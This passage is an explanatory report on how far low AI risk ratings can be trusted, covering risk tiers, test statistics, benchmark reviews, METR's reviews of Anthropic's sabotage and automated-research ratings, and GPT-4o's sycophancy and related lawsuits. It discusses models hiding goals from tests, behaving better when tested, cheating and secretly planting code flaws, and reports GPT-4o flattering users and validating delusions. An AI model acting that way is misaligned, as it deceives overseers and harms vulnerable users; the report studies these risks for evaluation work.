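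| Anthropic: very low but not negligible | One model and the controls around it | Sabotage by the model itself | Deliberate misuse by people | Supports the decision to use the model |
| Google DeepMind: level not reached | A model's ability | Severe harm from misuse, AI research or loss of control | Harm below the severe scale | No safeguards required for that level |
| EU summaries: minimal risk | A use of AI | Health, safety and fundamental rights | Dangers of uses on no list | No specific duties |
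| Common Sense Media: minimal | A product and its intended users | Harm to young people | Weapons, cyberattacks | Advice to parents |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory: green | A model, one area at a time | Seven kinds of frontier risk | Most everyday harms | Ordinary release with monitoring |

Each row covers a different set of risks. Someone who wants to know whether a system is safe for a lonely teenager will learn almost nothing from the developers' thresholds, and the Common Sense rating is as little help to an official worried about power grids.

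### What risk tiers are for

*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) argues for keeping such labels rather than publishing only the test results. The memo draws on a meeting of experts from government, industry, universities and civil society at the University of Oxford. It defines risk tiers as categories of expected harm that determine in advance what a developer will do about a system in each one.

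"In advance" is the important part of that definition. A company that has just spent heavily on a new model has strong reasons to find its test results reassuring. That is harder if it announced two years earlier that a certain result would require stronger safeguards, and outsiders can hold it to its promise. To set tiers, a company also has to think about what could go wrong before anything does, and the public can see from them how much risk it is being asked to accept. A table of test scores has these benefits only if somebody has attached consequences to the scores.

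OpenAI's experience in August 2026 gives this argument some support. The company slowed work on a valuable model because of a threshold it had written more than a year before, and cited that threshold as the reason. It might have slowed the work anyway after the Hugging Face incident. But without a definition of Critical, outsiders would have had much less to judge its response against.

Caputo and colleagues are less satisfied with how developers set the tiers. Most developers rely on tests of ability, which are fairly easy to run. These tests can miss a dangerous skill in a model that is weak at related tasks, and they establish only the minimum a model can do. They also leave out who will use the model and how well defended the targets are. For example, a model that can write a working attack on hospital computers is more dangerous where hospitals rarely update their software.

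The memo therefore recommends that developers estimate the likelihood and severity of harm in numbers wherever they can, as the nuclear and aviation industries do. In its example, an 85% chance of a minor harm and a 1% chance of a serious one might both be acceptable, while a 95% chance of the minor harm and a 5% chance of the serious one might not. Cybersecurity is a good place to start, because companies and governments already record attacks, and small attacks will probably come before large ones.

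Other risks don't suit this approach. The consequences of losing control of an AI system could vary so much that any estimate would have huge error bars, and damage to people's rights is hard to express as a number. For these risks, Caputo and colleagues propose that developers work through a set of scenarios. Only if that fails too would developers use their current method, tiers based on ability alone. Those tiers may still be the best option for many risks, since a made-up probability is no better than a real test score, but an ability threshold shouldn't be mistaken for an estimate of harm.

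They also want developers to reassess a system repeatedly, from before training until after release. A rating depends partly on safeguards, attackers and defences, and these change even when the model doesn't. Developers should eventually weigh benefits as well, though researchers can't yet measure them well enough to compare them with the risks.

Better measurement wouldn't settle where the lines should go. Someone has to decide that a 1% chance of serious harm is acceptable and a 5% chance is not, and Caputo and colleagues call this a political question that governments have so far largely left to the companies. Each company also rates only its own systems, while the public is exposed to all of them. If ten developers each accepted an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, the chance of at least one disaster would be

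1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%

By the memo's example, a 1% risk would be acceptable and a 9.6% risk would be well over the limit, even though none of the ten companies would have broken its own rule.

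## How much evidence stands behind a low rating?

The 1% in that example is an assumption. A developer would need evidence to show that its model's real risk was below 1%, and some low ratings have much more evidence behind them than others. The testers may have ruled the harm out with a test that would very probably have found it, they may have failed to find it with a test that could have missed it, or they may not have looked for it at all.

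Someone who has lost her keys might empty her handbag onto the table, glance round the kitchen and forget to check the car. She can truthfully say that she hasn't found her keys in any of the three places, but she has searched only the handbag thoroughly enough to rule it out.

A spam filter in the EU's "minimal risk" tier may be like the car, because nobody has to test it first.

### What a test without failures shows

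Suppose that testers send a model 1,000 requests for help with something dangerous, and it refuses every one. Its true failure rate could still be above zero. If the model fails at a rate p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that fits a clean result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

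When a model passes every trial in a test, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on its failure rate at about three divided by the number of trials. For 1,000 trials, that is 0.3%. If the model really failed at that rate, about one such test in twenty would still show no failures.

| Trials, all without a failure | Highest failure rate that fits, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
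| 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% (one in a million) |

Whether 0.3% is low enough depends on the harm. That rate may be fine for rude answers, but someone who wants help with a weapon can keep trying. At 0.3% per attempt, 1,000 independent attempts give a 95% chance of at least one success.

The rule also assumes that the trials are independent. If the 1,000 requests are 20 questions, each worded 50 ways, and the model treats all the wordings of a question alike, the testers have in effect run only 20 trials. The true failure rate could then be as high as 14%.

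### Test prompts and real requests

To estimate how often a model fails in use, testers would need a random sample of what people type into it, but they rarely have one. Before release, there may be few users to sample, and after release, dangerous requests are so rare that 1,000 ordinary conversations might not include any. Testers therefore write difficult prompts themselves or collect ones that made earlier models fail. The failure rate they measure can be higher than in ordinary use because the prompts are so hard, or lower if attackers think of something the testers didn't.

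In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) suggest a partial correction: multiplying the share of test prompts that a model doesn't refuse by how common such requests are in real conversations. In their example, Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of test prompts about self-harm and 95.1% of hateful ones. In a collection of real chatbot conversations, about 5 requests in 10,000 concerned self-harm and 14 in 10,000 were hateful. Multiplying gives about 1 unrefused self-harm request and 7 unrefused hateful requests per 100,000 requests.

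The model let through hateful prompts about twice as often as self-harm prompts in the tests, and this estimate puts the ratio at about six to one in real use. The estimate assumes that real users word their requests much as the testers did. It also doesn't account for severity, and one bad answer to a suicidal teenager may matter more than seven insults.

Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, standard sets of tests with fixed scoring. Of these, 170 (81%) tested only for risks that researchers already understood, using prompts chosen in advance. Another 33 searched for new ways to trigger known problems, and only 2 looked for problems that nobody had foreseen. For 166 of the benchmarks (79%), the main or only result was a proportion of passes and failures. Just 36 distinguished between more and less severe harms, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for where they drew the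 lines. Only 72 were explicit about their blind spots, so readers of the other 138 have to work out for themselves what was not tested.

These figures describe published benchmarks. Developers also hire experts to attack their models using methods that aren't in any benchmark, so the evidence behind a system card can be broader.

In *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) reviewed 26 popular benchmarks and listed 57 ways a benchmark could mislead someone deciding whether to use a model. For example, developers who can run a benchmark as often as they like can keep adjusting a model until it passes. They also listed 196 precautions against such failures.

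The BenchRisk scoring system gives each problem a severity between 0 and 1 and assumes it will happen unless the benchmark's makers have taken precautions. Allowing unlimited runs, for example, has a severity of 0.8. Restricting runs cuts the likelihood by 70%, so the remaining risk is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. All 26 benchmarks scored this way had significant risk in at least one of five areas: how much they cover, how easy they are to understand, and whether their results are consistent, correct and likely to stay useful.

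BenchRisk is harsh by design, because a precaution that a benchmark's makers took but didn't document gets no credit. The numbers are also expert guesses. When five of the researchers separately scored the same benchmark, they all agreed on 117 of the 196 precautions. Many benchmarks were also built to help researchers compare models, not to help a hospital choose one. The study gives good reason not to base a decision on a benchmark score alone, but it doesn't show that the benchmark scores are wrong.

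### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

In most biology tests, a model answers questions. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps people do laboratory work. They randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the models' usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet. For eight weeks, both groups worked in a laboratory on tasks that together model the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

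The researchers had registered their main measure in advance, the number of people who completed three core tasks. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

This is much stronger evidence than a quiz score, but it doesn't rule out that AI helps. So few people finished that the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it runs from 0.24 to 2.62. AI could have cut the success rate to about a quarter or raised it more than two and a half times. The researchers had planned for about 19% to finish without AI and 40% with it. At the actual completion rates, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing.

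There were signs of a modest benefit. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more people reached the step in the AI group than in the other group. In an analysis added afterwards, the researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

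Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. The models date from mid-2025, and the participants were mostly undergraduates with four hours of training in using them. But the trial also gives a reason to doubt alarming test scores. The models did well on written biology tests, but they often gave these novices wrong genetic sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

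Brent and McKelvey, two RAND researchers writing shortly before the trial's results came out, were more worried. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025) argues that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier, and that this may create a false sense of security. Tacit knowledge is the practical skill that people supposedly need and can't get from text. One of the paper's cases is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. A trial measures what happens to a typical participant, which he was not. But one bomb-maker's success is weak evidence about viruses, or about how much an AI model would have helped.

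### Sabotage: a low rating with weak supports

Such a trial would be much harder to run on sabotage, because the concern is what a model might do on its own initiative over months of work inside a company. Anthropic had to rely on several kinds of evidence when it judged the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 to be "very low but not negligible". It gave METR, the evaluation organisation, an unredacted copy of its report and answered more than two dozen questions.

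The argument rested on four general claims:

1. Anthropic's training is unlikely to produce a model with dangerous goals of its own.
2. Anthropic's tests found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6.
3. The model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from those tests.
4. It is not good enough at secret reasoning and long-term planning to do ambitious harm while people are monitoring it.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* accepts all of these except the third, which the reviewers were uncertain about. That uncertainty matters because if a model could hide its goals, failing to find any would be weak evidence that it had none.

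The reviewers knew of some minor misbehaviour, such as cheating, that Anthropic's assessment hadn't caught, so they suspected it had missed other problems. Models may also recognise a test and behave better in it than in real use. The reviewers' other main objection was that Anthropic had little evidence of what Opus 4.6 couldn't do. It relied mainly on a small survey of its own staff, and the reviewers doubted that this would reliably catch a worrying new ability.

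In March 2026, METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It said it was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

Public use can reveal problems that no tester thought of, but it is better evidence against obvious failures than hidden ones. If Opus 4.6 often wrecked its users' work, somebody would have noticed within weeks, but a flaw it had secretly planted in code might go unnoticed for years. This evidence also arrives only after release, so it can't help a company decide whether to release the model.

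Some of the reassurance came from information that Anthropic's readers didn't have. Anthropic had scanned its training exercises for any that might reward a model for seeking power. It told METR privately that the scan had failed on 4% of them and that a basic human check had found nothing more worrying in those. After learning this and other details, METR's reviewers downgraded one criticism from significant to minor. They generally approved of Anthropic's five redactions, which hadn't much affected their conclusions.

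### Automated research: a survey of 16 people

In May, METR (2026) was more critical of another part of Anthropic's case. It concluded that the company's February risk report did not adequately support the "very low" rating it gave to the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development. A model that could do research without people might greatly speed up dangerous work, including work on more powerful AI.

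Most of Anthropic's automated tests for this ability were no longer informative because Opus 4.6 scored too well on them, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 1% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was 45%.

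Five of the 16 participants initially chose something higher. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. It explained that the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But one of the five never directly answered the question, and Anthropic told the reviewers that this person "was clearly answering something different".

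The reviewers saw no sign of strong pressure on the five, though they had only summaries of the conversations. They pointed out that questioning only the people who gave worrying answers could bias the result towards reassurance. Anthropic also told employees in the survey's opening line that it would use the survey to rule the capability in or out, and one heading referred to abilities "we don't expect to see". The reviewers doubted that people can accurately judge AI's effect on their own work, because METR's earlier trials with software developers had suggested that they can't.

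Their deeper objection was that a model could speed up progress enormously without fully automating research, by running all the experiments while people chose the direction. Anthropic had tried to show that the model couldn't fully automate research, but even a perfect survey on that question wouldn't have ruled out such a speedup.

The updated version, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, leaves out two of the original criticisms. The reviewers expected Anthropic to disclose that one employee had not answered the question and to add "modest" to its description of the software improvements. They had no remaining complaints about how Anthropic presented its evidence, but their main verdict didn't change.

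METR's reviewers still agreed that the risk was very low. With only Anthropic's original report, they would probably have disagreed. METR's own tests persuaded them, along with months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. Anthropic also gave them examples of the model's mistakes and some internal monitoring results, which helped but weren't enough alone. The label was probably right, but the evidence published with it was too weak to support it.

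Anthropic could have vetoed either version of the review but didn't, and it made no redactions. It had also conceded in its comments on the survey that it expected assessments like this to become "substantially more ambiguous".

### From "very low" to "low"

In August, Anthropic raised its rating of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Readers could easily miss this change of judgement because the two ratings differ by only one word. The same difference had been a mistake in June, when Anthropic (2026) corrected a system card's summary from "low" to "very low" to match the detailed section.

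Anthropic also disclosed that from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that stop its models from helping with biological weapons did not cover the platforms on which contractors give feedback on the models. About 50,000 people had access. The gap doesn't show that any of them misused their access, but a low rating that depends on a safeguard also needs evidence that the safeguard is on.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But the reviewers thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

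The public version of Anthropic's report made AI's effect on the company's research speed look clearer than the private version did. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was a factor of just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but it also considered an overall factor above two plausible.

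The outside estimate is uncertain too. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes an 11-week investigation in which a small METR team studied internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and it fell to 1.4 times when they included models from other companies.

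Outsiders can't easily check any of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the reviewers had found most informative. The company's stated reason was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason, since publishing the evidence might speed up the race that worries the reviewers, but the redactions leave the public relying on their judgement.

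Some outside reviews involve less access than this. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and they call the review "relatively lightweight". They expected the terms of future reviews to differ because Anthropic had since announced new arrangements for independent evaluators. A reader who learns only that outsiders reviewed a rating can't tell whether they spent eleven weeks inside the company or read one document.

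### Would the tests catch a sudden jump?

In November, Anthropic judged that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed its higher threshold, the one for novel chemical and biological weapons. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but doubts the method (*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

Anthropic asked teams to complete demanding research projects with Mythos 5.2's help. Experts graded the reports and estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. In one project, which involved viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of the 16 participants said they couldn't have finished within the allotted 16 hours without the model. But no report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model still made "subtle yet pervasive" errors of judgement, such as overestimating how original its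 ideas were.

Mowshowitz thinks it unlikely that such a modest improvement took the model past the threshold. He worries that somebody will eventually find a way around these weaknesses, and that Anthropic's tests won't show it in advance. He also wants the company to say what results would have crossed the threshold. Without that, outsiders can't tell whether a model fell well short of it or Anthropic moved it as the scores rose.

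Comparing each model with the one before works well while progress is gradual. An alert threshold, like Google DeepMind's, adds some warning, but a big enough jump could take a model past both the alert and critical levels at once. A jump might not require a new model. If the main obstacle is poor judgement, a team might overcome it by having an expert or a second AI check the model's ideas, and the developer's original test scores would stay the same.

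Anthropic also judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed one of its thresholds for automated research, and Mowshowitz does dispute that decision. He cites the estimate that AI had nearly doubled the pace of progress inside Anthropic. METR (2026), which tested the model before release, thought it was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research, but was uncertain. These views are compatible, because AI can double the pace of research long before it can do all of it.

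## How can an AI system with low ratings still cause harm?

An AI system can hurt people even if its low ratings are correct and come from good tests. It may cause a kind of harm that the ratings don't cover, or the risk to each user may be tiny but the number of users enormous. GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI added to ChatGPT in May 2024, is a well-documented example of the first problem.

### What OpenAI rated

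OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), published that August, rates the model in the four categories of the company's first scale.

| Category | Rating | Some of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low | With ten attempts at each hacking challenge, it solved 19% of those at high-school level, none at college level and 1% at professional level |
| Biological threats | Low | Experts and novices answered questions about making a biological weapon, with the model's help or with only the internet |
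| Persuasion | Medium, by a narrow margin | Its political messages beat professional writers' articles in 3 of 12 comparisons, but not overall |
| Autonomy | Low | It failed all 100 trials of copying itself and surviving without human help |

OpenAI rated GPT-4o's voice low risk for persuasion, but in surveys of more than 3,800 Americans, a conversation with the AI voice shifted opinions about 65% as much as a conversation with a person. The model's overall rating was medium because OpenAI used the highest of its four ratings, which came from the persuasiveness of the model's writing.

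None of the four categories covers what happens to someone who talks to the model every night about her troubles. Persuasion comes closest, but OpenAI tested whether the model could change people's political opinions, not whether they came to depend on it.

OpenAI did discuss dependence in an unrated part of the same document. Some early testers had talked to the model as though they had a bond with it, for example by saying "This is our last day together." OpenAI wrote that these instances "appear benign", using the word in its everyday sense, but wanted to study what might happen over longer periods. It also thought people could become over-reliant on a model that remembered personal details. Someone who read only the ratings would not have learned about this risk.

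### The update that flattered users

OpenAI kept retraining GPT-4o after its release. On 25 April 2025 it finished rolling out an update that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company knew something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

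In one stage of training, OpenAI scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, it added scores based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the new scores, combined with other changes, weakened the influence of the main score, which had been keeping flattery in check.

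The update had done well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off. But none of OpenAI's pre-launch tests tracked sycophancy, and its research on emotional reliance wasn't yet part of the process. The safety tests that could stop a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, although the company also checked answers to questions about suicide and health. OpenAI launched the update and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

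A model that refuses to help a bomb-maker may still agree with a frightened man that his family is plotting against him. Unlike the bomb-maker, he isn't trying to misuse the model, and he may be pleased with the answer.

The episode doesn't show that the 2024 ratings were mistaken. A sycophantic model is no better at hacking, and it isn't necessarily more persuasive, since it mostly agrees with what the user already thinks. OpenAI had already removed persuasion from its framework ten days before the update.

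### Signs of distress among users

In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated the percentage of users who showed signs of serious distress or dependence in their conversations with ChatGPT. The last column below converts each percentage to a number of people, using the August 2025 figure of 700 million weekly users.

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Out of 700 million |
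|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1,050,000 |
| Possible signs of a psychosis or mania emergency | 0.07% | 490,000 |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1,050,000 |

Some people appear in more than one row, so the rows can't be added. The estimates are also rough, because such conversations are rare and hard to detect. If a detector wrongly flagged one in a thousand users, the estimated share would be about 0.1% even if nobody was in distress. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change substantially as its methods improve.

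Signs of distress in users do not show that ChatGPT caused the distress. In American government surveys, about one adult in twenty reports having seriously considered suicide in the past year, and some of them will tell a chatbot. People may also turn to ChatGPT because they are already unwell. It may have made some of them worse and helped others, but OpenAI's percentages don't measure either effect. To do that, researchers would have to compare similar people who did and didn't use the system, or who used different versions of it.

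OpenAI asked mental health experts to compare answers from GPT-4o and a new version of GPT-5 in difficult conversations. The newer model gave 52% fewer undesirable answers in conversations about suicide and self-harm, 42% fewer in those about emotional reliance and 39% fewer in those about other mental health problems. The experts agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time, but the differences are large enough to make it more plausible that the choice of model affects vulnerable people. The comparison didn't measure what happened to users.

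OpenAI also added emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard tests for future models. In an automated test of difficult mental health conversations, the previous version of GPT-5 behaved as OpenAI wanted 27% of the time, and the new version did so 92% of the time. OpenAI built these tests from cases that its existing models handled badly, so 27% isn't typical of ordinary conversations. Still, the previous version had a lot of room for improvement in an area that the framework's ratings had never covered.

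### The lawsuits

In August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI over his suicide, alleging that ChatGPT had validated his suicidal thoughts. They claimed wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). Seven more suits followed in November, four of them over suicides. Their central allegation was that OpenAI knowingly released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic (Fortune, 2025).

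San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) brought twelve suits together in February so that one judge could manage them. All twelve arose from GPT-4o, according to Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update*, which comes from lawyers for some of the families. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that the group had grown to 33 suits by 1 December 2026.

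The two sides still disagree about whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. The maker of a defective product can be liable even if it was not careless, so OpenAI would benefit if the court accepted its argument that ChatGPT is a service.

The Daily Journal (2026) reported that in April a federal judge declined to pause a separate suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes another suit, by parents who say their daughter died after ChatGPT drew up a schedule for reducing her seizure medication.

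Eight American states sued OpenAI in October, after Florida did so in June. They mainly allege that the company made unfounded claims of safety, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The examples of harm in the states' complaints include encouraging delusions and giving dangerous medical advice or poor tax advice.

OpenAI is contesting the allegations in the families' lawsuits. But a win for the families wouldn't show that GPT-4o's ratings were false, because the ratings didn't cover users' mental health.

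### Small risks and large numbers

The second route to harm is scale, even if the label leaves no risk out. A risk that is low for each user can still injure a great many people if the system has enough users, somewhat as a benign tumour can do harm simply by being big.

Geoffrey Rose, a British epidemiologist, argued in 1985 that a large number of people at small risk can produce more cases of a disease than a small number at high risk. One of his examples was Down's syndrome. The chance of having an affected baby rises steeply with the mother's age, but women under 30 had about half of the affected babies because they had so many babies overall. Mothers aged 40 and over had only 13%.

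The arithmetic is simple:

expected cases = people exposed × risk per person

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. Nobody knows the risk of serious harm per user, so the rates in this table are invented.

| System | People exposed | Risk per person in a year | Expected cases in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widely used chatbot | 1.2 billion | 1 in 100,000 | 12,000 |
| Specialist tool | 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 100 |

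The specialist tool is a thousand times as dangerous to each user, but the chatbot harms 120 times as many people. To reduce the number of people the chatbot harms to 100, its maker would have to cut the risk to each user to one in 12 million.

The number of cases also depends on the period the risk covers, which a label such as "low" seldom includes. If the risk were one in 100,000 per week rather than per year, the chatbot would cause about 624,000 cases a year.

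A user and a health minister can therefore reach different conclusions from the same rate. The user is right not to worry much about a risk of one in 100,000, but the minister has 12,000 cases to consider and may have trouble finding them. If the harm is common, such as depression, that many extra cases spread across the world wouldn't stand out in any country's statistics.

Testing before release is unlikely to find rare harms. By the rule of three, testers would need about 300,000 independent trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a risk is below one in 100,000. If that is each user's risk per year, each trial would have to be one person using the system for a year.

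An average can also hide a group at much higher risk. Suppose that 0.15% of the 1.2 billion users, or 1.8 million people, were in a vulnerable state, and that all 12,000 cases came from this group. Each of its members would face a risk of one in 150 and everyone else would face none, but the average would still be one in 100,000. The company would then do best to concentrate on recognising the vulnerable users. If the risk were spread evenly, it would have to make the system slightly safer for everybody.

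### Harms that build up

Some harms develop over weeks of conversation, so a test that grades one answer at a time can miss them. Suppose a model gives a seriously bad answer once in a thousand times. It would score 99.9% on a test of single answers, but if the errors were independent, someone who received 500 answers would have a 39% chance of getting at least one that was seriously bad (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰).

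A model's answers in a long conversation probably aren't independent, since each depends on what came before. A model that has agreed with a user's suspicions fifty times may be more likely to agree again. OpenAI calls long conversations a particularly challenging setting. For its October 2025 tests, it wrote a new set of long conversations, based on real situations and chosen because models were likely to fail, and estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable.

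The suit over Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026, alleges a gradual change of this sort. He had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork. According to the suit, it became a philosophy mentor after he mentioned a book about the emperor Marcus Aurelius, and the conversations grew darker. His father told KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* that "flourishing" and its Greek equivalent, "eudaimonia", came up 32 times in three sessions. Neither word would worry anyone checking a single reply. But the suit also alleges that after the boy told the chatbot he was thinking of suicide, it failed in ways that such a check ought to catch.

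*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that fixed sets of test questions can't capture harms that emerge through sustained use. It recommends studying people and AI systems together, with a comparison group that works without AI. The paper is mainly concerned with criminals who use AI to do more damage, but the same design would suit dependence or delusion if the study ran long enough. Such a study would be hard to run ethically, because researchers can't knowingly expose vulnerable people to a model that might make their condition worse.

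Other harms may be small for each person but add up across a society. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK): Human-Centered AI Safety for Youth* (Saha, Yu and Wang, 2026) reviewed 100 studies of children and teenagers. In some, children asked AI for complete answers before trying a problem themselves. In others, pupils took questions to the AI instead of to their classmates, and quiet pupils began asking their teachers even less. A teacher might not notice a problem in any one child, but a generation that practised reasoning a little less could be worse off.

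The review collects reported concerns as well as observed effects, so it can't show how common these changes are or how long they last. It does show that for most of the risks, researchers had only proposed a safeguard. When they evaluated one, they often measured its technical performance rather than whether it kept children from harm.

Rose also explained why a slight change across a population can matter. Suppose scores on a loneliness scale follow a bell curve, and people count as severely lonely if they score more than two standard deviations above the average. About 2.3% of people would. If everyone's score rose by a tenth of a standard deviation, too little for most people to notice, the share above the same cutoff would rise to about 2.9%. Among 1.2 billion people, that would mean roughly 7 million more who are severely lonely. This arithmetic doesn't show whether chatbots shift loneliness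 at all, or in which direction.

### Should the ratings cover these harms?

OpenAI has good reason to leave its framework as narrow as it is. If rules that can halt a model's development also covered flattery and bad tax advice, OpenAI would have to halt development repeatedly or make the rules too loose to stop anything. Common harms also produce complaints and incidents that a company can learn from, and the company can often reverse the cause. OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic update within days, which it couldn't do with a released virus.

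This argument works only if something else can stop a launch over harms that the framework leaves out. In April 2025, nothing reliably did so for sycophancy. OpenAI has since promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, and it has added the new mental health tests. The rollback was quick because the flattery was so obvious that users noticed it within a weekend. They would probably take much longer to notice a model that made them slightly more dependent each month, and a rollback cannot reverse deaths that have already occurred.

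The framework leaves these harms out of its ratings even when they are large, because they fall outside its three categories. Twelve thousand deaths or grave injuries scattered among 1.2 billion users would meet its definition of severe harm but wouldn't affect a rating.

A system's benefits also grow with use. A lonely person may find some comfort in a chatbot, and someone planning suicide may get the number of a crisis line that she wouldn't have looked up. Suppose that for every person the chatbot seriously harms, it helps ten in some equally important way. With 1.2 billion users, it would harm 12,000 people a year and help 120,000. With 10,000 users, it would harm one person every ten years and help one person a year. The ratio of people helped to people harmed is the same in both cases, so having many users is not in itself a reason to withdraw a system.

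Having many users is a reason to spend more on making the system safer. A change that halved the risk would prevent 6,000 cases a year among 1.2 billion users, but only one every twenty years among 10,000. The people helped are also mostly not the people harmed, and the families of the 12,000 harmed can take no comfort from the 120,000 good outcomes.

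## Do readers take a low rating as a promise of safety?

Some readers probably do, but there is little direct evidence. Most experiments on AI labels have tested seals of approval or warnings rather than ratings such as "low risk". They have also measured how much people trust a system, without asking which dangers people think the label rules out. The surveys about "benign" left a similar gap. Researchers know more about "light" cigarettes and storm forecasts, where familiar words have misled people.

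### Seals of approval

*Beyond Black Boxes* (De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with invented AI systems. In the largest, 846 people, nearly all living in the UK, read about systems that judged job and university applications or recommended music and television series. For some participants, one system carried a seal meaning that a panel of experts had checked it against European criteria for trustworthy AI.

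| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | Without the seal | With the seal |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the system's competence | 4.27 | 5.06 |
| Trust in its goodwill and integrity | 3.75 | 4.69 |
| Intention to use it | 3.40 | 4.04 |

These differences range from about 0.4 to 0.8 standard deviations, which is large for a small logo and a paragraph of text. The seal raised trust about as much for a system that could reject a job application as for one that picked songs. In a smaller experiment, a seal that named the seven criteria raised trust more than a plain one, although a list of criteria doesn't show how well the system met them.

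The extra trust may be reasonable, since the participants knew almost nothing else about these systems and an expert check is a good reason to trust one. The participants were also told when a system had not received a seal, so distrust of those systems may account for part of the gap.

Colours have a similar effect. For *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2026) showed 100 German-speaking adults imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants with red, yellow or green labels. Trust, intention to use and the price people would pay all rose from red to green, although Pfeuffer deliberately didn't explain how good a product had to be to earn each colour. Participants rated products with no label about the same as yellow ones. If real customers respond the same way, a company with a product rated red would do better to leave the label off.

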